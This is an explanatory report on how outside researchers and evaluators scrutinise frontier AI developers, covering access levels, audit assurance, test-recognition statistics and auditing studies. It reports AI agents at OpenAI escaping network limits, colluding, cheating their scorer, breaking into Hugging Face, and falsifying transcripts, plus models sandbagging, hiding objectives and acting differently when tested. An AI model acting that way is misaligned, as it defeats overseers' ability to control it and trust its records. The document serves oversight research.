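# Outside Scrutiny of AI Development and Researchers' Influence over It, Without Central Control

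## Why do outside researchers see and influence so little of frontier AI development?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers do much of their research in private, but university scientists, government testers and independent evaluators examine some of their models, practices and claims. Examination by people a developer does not employ is called outside scrutiny. Its reach depends first on what outsiders can see, which depends on how a company makes a model.

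### How a company makes a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run an enormous body of text and other data through a model, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, though recent figures are incomplete because several companies stopped disclosing them. In post-training, staff use example answers, human ratings and automatically scored tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long jobs by itself. This stage determines much of a model's conduct, including whether it refuses dangerous requests.

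A company also evaluates a model while developing it. An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding a security hole in software, or what it tends to do, such as cheating when a task is too hard. The company writes or picks most of these tests. Sometimes it lets an outside group of its choosing run some too, but how much access the group gets varies widely.

Deployment has two steps. The first, internal deployment, is easy to overlook: a company uses the model for its own code and research, often before any release. Public release comes later, if at all. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI counted 45 available through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. Others came with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

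Most outsiders first see a model at release, after staff have settled the data, the training rewards and the tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who holds authority over frontier AI, describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. An outsider who tests the finished model can only guess at these earlier decisions.

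### How the research moved to companies

Academia produced the largest number of notable machine learning models each year until 2014, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, industry produced 51 and academia 15. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 87 from industry and one from academia. The 2025 count comes from a hand-picked list, not a census, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Industry's share of the largest models had already risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*.

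Cost is much of the reason outside researchers see and influence so little of frontier AI development. In 2017, Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer, the design behind today's language models. Six years later, it spent almost $200 million on computing for one model, Gemini Ultra.

Academic researchers have far less computing power than the largest AI companies. Brookings reports that in 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s, then Nvidia's best chip for AI, and in the same week Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The biggest university purchase that Klyman and colleagues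 mention, 600 H100s for the University of Texas at Austin in 2024, is about 1/2,900 of that. This comparison overstates the gap in research, since OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers and Texas may have bought more since. But individual academics have access to much less than a university's total. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four such chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more.

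Little of the AI computing power outside the frontier laboratories is public. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that the five best-equipped developers had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But by Epoch AI's count, the private sector's share of global capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, which has more than 10,000 H100s for academics, is an exception.

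AI companies also have far more money to spend than outside researchers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president has testified that the figure for 2026 would be $50 billion. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre for the country's shared AI research resource. The two sums buy different things, but they show the difference in scale. The share of proposals the foundation funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal 2025.

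Researchers have also moved to industry, though that trend may have turned. Industry hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, and writers still quote the 2020 figure as if it were current. According to published notes on the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia, a "notable reversal". This doesn't show where the most experienced researchers go. Klyman and colleagues put average pay at $113,000 for a computer science professor and $335,000 for a research scientist at a company such as Meta. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the difference in computing power as another reason professors leave. In September 2026, Frazier was still warning in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the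 AI Labs* (2026) that the loss of researchers to industry could deprive society of the expertise to govern what the companies build.

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed a large number of AI researchers for *Resource Democratization*, and told AIhub in an interview that academics are probably much less concerned about computing power than policymakers believe. Their explanation is that academics without chips had already settled into topics that need few. Academics can be content with those topics, but outside scrutiny suffers when they stop studying frontier models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) documents this shift. Fewer purely academic teams do the research that needs the most computing, especially on large general-purpose models, and more academics work with models that companies have trained and made public.

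### What companies withhold, and their reasons

Training methods are the clearest example of what outside researchers can't see. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, while four came with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, dataset size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive models.

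Outside researchers can learn less about companies' AI work from scientific papers than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has dropped since a peak between 2018 and 2021. John Ioannidis, who studies research practice at Stanford, and colleagues looked for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a paper or preprint, according to a Chinese news report on the work, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had led five or more. The count omits blog posts and technical reports, which many companies now prefer, so companies that have led no papers may still share research in those forms.

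Internal deployment is even harder for outsiders to see, and it may be growing in importance. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a November 2026 Axios report that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did, outsiders would lose even the late look they now get at finished products, while the companies kept using the models to do research and write code.

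Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Outside researchers had no logs to check.

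Companies defend this secrecy by citing trade secrets, security and privacy. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas whose remarks Roughly Daily reprinted, points out that patents protect a drug company's published discoveries, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their products on it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. The security concern is that publishing a training method would help hostile governments as well as rivals, and that a full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards can serve as instructions for bypassing them. The privacy concern is that records of a model's use contain customers' conversations.

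These reasons are real, but they justify different amounts of secrecy. Privacy justifies removing names from an incident report, but hardly justifies hiding how many incidents there were. Security often justifies delaying disclosure or telling a few trusted people first. Trade secrecy has no obvious limit, because almost any fact about training could be useful to a competitor. An outsider who has not seen the material cannot tell which reason a company is really relying on.

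### Influence in the other direction

Companies have a good deal of influence over academics. *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2025) draws on interviews with 90 academics in university-based AI research networks. National funders and university leaders encourage company investment, and researchers use the companies' interest to pursue their own goals, though at times they put those goals second. More subtly, researchers come to favour results that scale and transfer between many uses, as a technology firm would, over work that fits one local setting. Interviews can show how such influence works but not how common it is, and academics in these networks probably deal with companies more than their colleagues do.

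Selective access has a similar effect without changing any researcher's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of a collaboration on social media data whose two academic leads already had ties to Meta and could recruit only people who had worked on an earlier project with the company. Journals favor large datasets, and the chosen researchers have them, so their methods and questions gain influence in the field even if nobody behaved badly.

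Some academics expect much worse. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) predicts that if the companies' plans succeed even partially, universities and research institutes will either disappear or depend wholly on a few corporations. This is only a forecast in a polemic, but the dependence it describes extends what Berman and colleagues already heard about.

Scholars disagree about how universities should respond. Klyman and colleagues want public money to put academia back at the frontier. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities can no longer compete there and should judge and curate knowledge instead. The second plan is cheaper, but it depends on universities being able to examine AI systems, which Chesterman and Loy say is becoming harder.

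### Visibility, contestability and collective response

Outsiders' influence on a developer has three parts. One is visibility, their ability to learn what a company is building, how, and with what results. OpenAI's disclosure of its runaway agents is an example, and it led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

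Contestability is the ability to test a developer's claim or decision, dispute it, and get an answer. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial facial-recognition systems and demonstrated gender and racial bias. They could run the tests because the systems were on the market. Researchers also need somewhere to raise a dispute, and machine learning has few good places for this. A position paper in *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, a panel at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, argues that the big conferences have no credible, prominent venue for critiques and corrections.

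Collective response means many researchers or institutions acting together on what they have learned. A mild example is the warning that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence gave in October 2026, reported in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026). The group said that when companies choose which researchers interpret AI results, they may restrict the mathematical community's freedom to act and pull it towards company priorities.

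Each of these depends on the one before. Nobody can dispute a safety test without knowing that it took place and what it measured. If a group acts together on an untested suspicion, the company can easily reply that its critics do not know the facts, and the group will probably split once some members believe that reply. The dependence is not absolute, since researchers can also band together to demand visibility in the first place. They would then be asking for the information they need to form a judgement.

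### Partial measures and central control

All of this stops short of central control, in which one authority could license, direct or halt the work of every AI developer. Under licensing, a regulator would have to approve a training run or a release, much as medicines regulators approve drugs before sale. Under a single project, one state or a group of states would take over frontier work and run it in one place, somewhat as European countries pooled particle physics research at CERN. An enforced halt would forbid development beyond some limit and give inspectors the means to catch anyone who exceeded it.

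Partial measures, such as access for evaluators, disclosure duties, funding conditions, release norms, staff protections and joint action by scientists, lack the power to stop development across companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the present arrangement as one in which building AI, checking it and stopping it are the jobs of separate groups, with nothing to connect them. Evaluators can inspect systems and issue warnings but cannot stop development, and a company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite a Cold War agreement from 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites, so rivals can sometimes check one another without a common authority above them.

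Developers control the models and the records, and decide whether to proceed. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models, usually by agreement with the developer, and government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute do similar work with public funding. Funders decide who gets grants and computing time. Universities employ many of the researchers who could check a company's claims, and conferences choose which findings to present. A developer's own staff see more than any of these outsiders, but have more to lose by speaking publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its safety methods, stayed, and said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for making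 a superintelligent system safe.

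## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to prove. To show that a model can write working attack code, they only have to get it to do so once, and an ordinary customer might manage that. It is much harder to show that a model will not sabotage its developer's software, or that a company ran the safety tests it describes. The evaluator then has to rule out sabotage or false reporting, and can do so only to the extent that the company gives them access to check.

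### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, an evaluator sends a model inputs and reads the outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several things a company can add without revealing the model's internal workings. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse dangerous requests. It can also show the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or let the evaluator switch off the filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. These additions matter because an ordinary user who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to help or unwilling. But no one can test more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results still depend on which prompts the evaluator thinks of.

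Access to a model's probabilities lets an evaluator measure how likely the model was to give an answer it did not give. Before a language model produces each token, it computes a score for every token it could produce, and these scores convert into probabilities. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who reads 1,000 outputs will probably not see it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only if they think to look for it.

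Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers, and they can reveal information that never reaches the output. Researchers usually read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model is lying. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open-weight models examined, with AUROC scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Such a probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects what the model does. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test.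 They then adjusted its activations, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, helps an evaluator find abilities that a model may not show in ordinary tests. A model may score badly because it lacks an ability or because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build sandbagging models and another team try to identify them. A little training on correct answers restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging. Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring the limit of a model's ability than for proving that it was sandbagging.

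An evaluator cannot learn from any of this whether the company uses the same model internally, or with the same safeguards. To find out, they need access to documents, logs, training data and staff. Documents record what a company tested and what it decided as a result. Logs record what a model did in real use. Training data can help explain why the model behaved that way. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes searching and clustering the data to trace suspicious behaviour to its origin. Staff can say whether anyone follows the written procedures, and may know of problems that an outsider would never think to ask about.

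An auditor who sees only part of this can assess that part correctly and still misjudge the company as a whole. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error. An auditor might approve the flagship product while a riskier model runs internally, or approve a configuration that the company changes a week later. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A company can also protect its public product well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

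### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. It names three standards that could count: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each.

Access Level 1, which is meant to reflect best practice, combines black-box access with limited information. The evaluator gets the helpful-only version of the model, its chain of thought and filters that can be switched on and off. The developer also provides the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a list of safeguards and an outline of the training data. Level 2, meant to reflect the state of the art, adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the company's test methods. Both levels give the evaluator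 at least 20 business days. Level 3 goes beyond the state of the art, with full access to activations, a breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

In practice, outside evaluators have had limited access. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model, but they thought developers could clearly provide Level 2 access. They also warned that one kind of access can't always replace another. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Evaluators also need enough time to use what they are given, and a thousand pages of documents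 are of limited use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much other people can rely on an evaluator's conclusion, whereas access levels describe what the evaluator receives.

| Level and duration | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor can find | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, with chain of thought and token scores; the company's written statements; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
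| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety arguments, decision records and past incidents; some training data; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; a full account of computing use; the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
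| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can catch carelessness but has to assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to satisfy a party that expects cheating, such as a rival state.

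Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Developers that spend billions on computing can easily afford these fees.

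### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a company's coding agent secretly disables a safety check. The evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and finds no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^1,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

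Suppose the company runs the agent 10 million times in its own work. A rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 cases. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one expected case, the evaluator would need about 30 million clean tests.

Even this modest bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 of the 1,000 tests provide evidence about its ordinary conduct, so the bound rises to 3%, or 300,000 cases. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results can limit our estimate of how often it misbehaves in real work. The evaluator usually doesn't know which situation applies.

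Evaluators have good reason to take seriously the possibility that a model behaves differently in tests it recognises than in deployment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), named for that difference, cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts. The model could have recognised the test more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out.

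The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect when reasoning models say they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), however, cites experiments in which a model's covert actions could increase when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may misbehave when it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

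More realistic tests help up to a point. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute collected records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used them to check how easily models could tell test scenarios from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They concluded that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A model given such a task has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details are.

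Logs partly solve this problem. If the evaluator draws 1,000 runs at random from the company's 10 million and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound on the rate of misconduct is again 0.3%, but it now applies to real work. Software could also search all 10 million runs, and the result would depend on how well the software spots misconduct. Internal deployment can produce these logs in time to inform the release decision. However, they can't show what a model would do in a situation it hasn't yet met, and the evaluator has to trust that the company has handed over all the logs.

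### Can evaluators manage with outputs alone?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Others call black-box access a necessary minimum, or say that the right access depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reviews this debate and cites one of the clearest results in favour of deep access, an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. The players had to identify a hidden objective that the organisers had built into a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access did not.

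The game shows that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can miss what another auditor finds with more access, but it doesn't show which part of the extra access mattered. The successful team had both the weights and the training data. If the data was decisive, the game is a better argument for access to company records than for access to the model's weights. One team's failure is also a very small sample.

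Taylor and colleagues provide more support for giving evaluators access to a model's internals. In their sandbagging game, methods that relied on outputs failed against models built to resist them. Probes on the activations did better, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators still misjudged most of the models.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 versions of an open-weight model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box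 tools helped on some of the easier models, but none matched the best black-box tools overall, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%.

The results from Sheshadri and colleagues don't show that access to outputs is enough. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and they found that it often failed to use good evidence when a tool produced it. A better investigator might get more from the same activations. They also gave it only one extra tool at a time, so they did not test the best black-box and white-box tools together. An auditor with access to activations would surely question the model as well. The most effective black-box tools also required more access than the public has. They made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the investigator chose, and an ordinary chat window allows none of these.

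More importantly, most of the gains were on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the stronger training against confession. *How to train your model organism* (2026), another study of deliberately flawed models, found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model puts its hidden bias into words and how often a black-box audit succeeds. Auditing from outputs works well when they reveal the hidden behaviour, so the case for deep access rests on models whose outputs don't.

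### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues think the argument about access has left out two other things an auditor needs: data, meaning how many queries they can make, and the computing power to analyse the results. Their framework for measuring all three has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task and the property to measure.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error of the auditor's estimate.
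3. Design a probe, a small neural network that turns what the auditor sees into a verdict.
4. List the resources to vary, and the amounts of each.
5. Train and test the probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat with other probe designs, keeping the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves that join combinations with equal scores.

The curves work like contour lines on a map. If one connects a point with a lot of access and little data to a point with little access and a lot of data, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

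They applied this to three tasks. In each, they first gave access only to the model's output, then added its scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. They measured computing power by the size of the probe.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with gaps of many sizes, and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because a fairness gap is calculated from a model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough of them.

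The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The test used 1,500 small classifiers. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries they made and however large their probe. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the one nearest the input by 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little. This matters because anyone who tests a model through a company's API is trusting that the answers come from that model and that input.

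The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from a benchmark in which the models were instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. Activations from the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully make up for a lack of access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and only 0.78 on Mistral when it used the reply text alone, though on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

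These scores fell sharply when the models lied in ways that were absent from the probe's training data. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. When models chose wrong answers to avoid helping a user with harmful aims, the probe performed close to chance on two of them, Meta's Llama and Mistral. More data often lowered the scores, and more access also lowered them for some kinds of lie, probably because the probe had learned features specific to one kind of lie. An auditor will not know beforehand how a model might lie, so 0.67 is a better guide to the score they can expect than 0.99.

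It is hard to say how much of this carries over to frontier models. An auditor can't run the procedure on a company's model, because it requires every level of access and a set of correct answers to train on. Researchers have to run it on models they control and hope the pattern holds. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each and were tiny compared with any language model. The third task covered one kind of audit, using benchmark transcripts. None of the three tasks included model weights, training data, deployment logs or an auditor who chooses each question based on the last answer. The level curves also use the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the scores, though a better probe might score higher.

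The numbers are therefore a poor basis for a legal standard, but the method suggests a better way to negotiate one. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, so that a company unwilling to open its model could offer more data or computing power instead. Their evidence suggests that this trade would be reasonable in a fairness audit but usually a bad one in lie detection, where thirty times as many transcripts did not make up for the lack of access to one hidden layer.

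### Theft, leaks and secure access

Developers have serious reasons to resist giving outside evaluators access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets them out. It was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts. An intruder who gets in through an evaluator's account could steal the weights, learn enough to build a similar model, or tamper with the original. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk in the paper's matrix of access types and threats. But even plain queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train a copy on the answers, as OpenAI has said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done. A model's output probabilities can reveal its size and design, and training data and logs may contain personal information.

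Leaks can happen without an attacker. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, therefore holds in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and weights protected.

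The size of these risks is less clear. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that not all of their examples involve evaluators. The LLaMA leak is the closest example, but in that case Meta had sent out the model's weights. The leak is therefore a strong argument against giving evaluators a copy of a model, but a much weaker one against letting them examine it on the company's own machines.

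Secure-access designs let an evaluator send requests through a special API and get back activations or the results of a fine-tuning run, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For documents, Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a few people read confidential files under strict rules. Hurel and colleagues recommend technical controls, such as logins that expire automatically and environments that block copying. They also recommend vetting evaluators, reviewing their sessions, and using contracts that require them to destroy data and report breaches. Most of these measures are routine in banking or computer security.

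The most ambitious design is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip where an evaluator's tests can run on a company's model without the company seeing the tests or the evaluator seeing the model. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with software from OpenMined, a non-profit. As of January 2026, they had tried it only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

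Security and good auditing can still conflict. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't watch, since a company that sees the questions can train its next model to pass, but Hurel and colleagues want developers to review evaluators' queries for signs of theft. An independent party could perhaps hold the query records and release them only if it suspected a breach. The conflict over scope is harder, because good security practice gives people access only to what a defined task requires, while an auditor at AAL-3 must be free to follow a lead anywhere in the company. When METR investigated OpenAI's runaway agents in August 2026, it had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

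## What happens when evaluators work inside an AI company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both began embedded evaluator programmes in the autumn of 2026. METR had already visited OpenAI that summer. The visit was short, but METR described its terms in enough detail to show how they affected what it could find out.

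### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could hack software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first report to the company, they questioned how it had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They pointed out gaps in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, the records of what each agent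 wrote and did. The investigators got more data by asking for it, though OpenAI was free to refuse.

The evaluators found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. These agents worked together on ways to fool the software that scored them, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. The agents also divided up the research, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. A company that knew only about the break-in would probably have treated it as ordinary cheating and missed the cooperation.

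In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified the record of some of their own actions, although only on a small scale. This matters for auditors who sample a company's logs, because they assume the logs record what happened.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To read all the transcripts on site, each investigator would have needed to read about 70 a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

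The terms of the visit limited what the investigators could study. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including the sequence of events, how the agents collaborated and how they tampered with their transcripts. The agreement did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators also could not query the main model, so they could not test their explanations of its behaviour by running it again under different conditions.

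So METR could explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. OpenAI described its own failures in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, for which it hired advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's account of why engineers who noticed strange traffic in May did not act on it until July.

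OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the visit. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR's dependence on good relations with companies was a less visible limit. METR writes that it knew its report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, which few auditors would admit. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would have been harsher if it didn't need companies to invite it back.

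### Why test a model before it is finished?

The model that contributed most to the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an evaluator who tested only finished products would not have seen it.

This is the clearest support for Apollo Research's argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the version of a model that the company was about to release. By then a badly trained model could already have started running without authorisation on the company's computers, or corrupted the training of its successor. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and that a finished model may recognise the tests.

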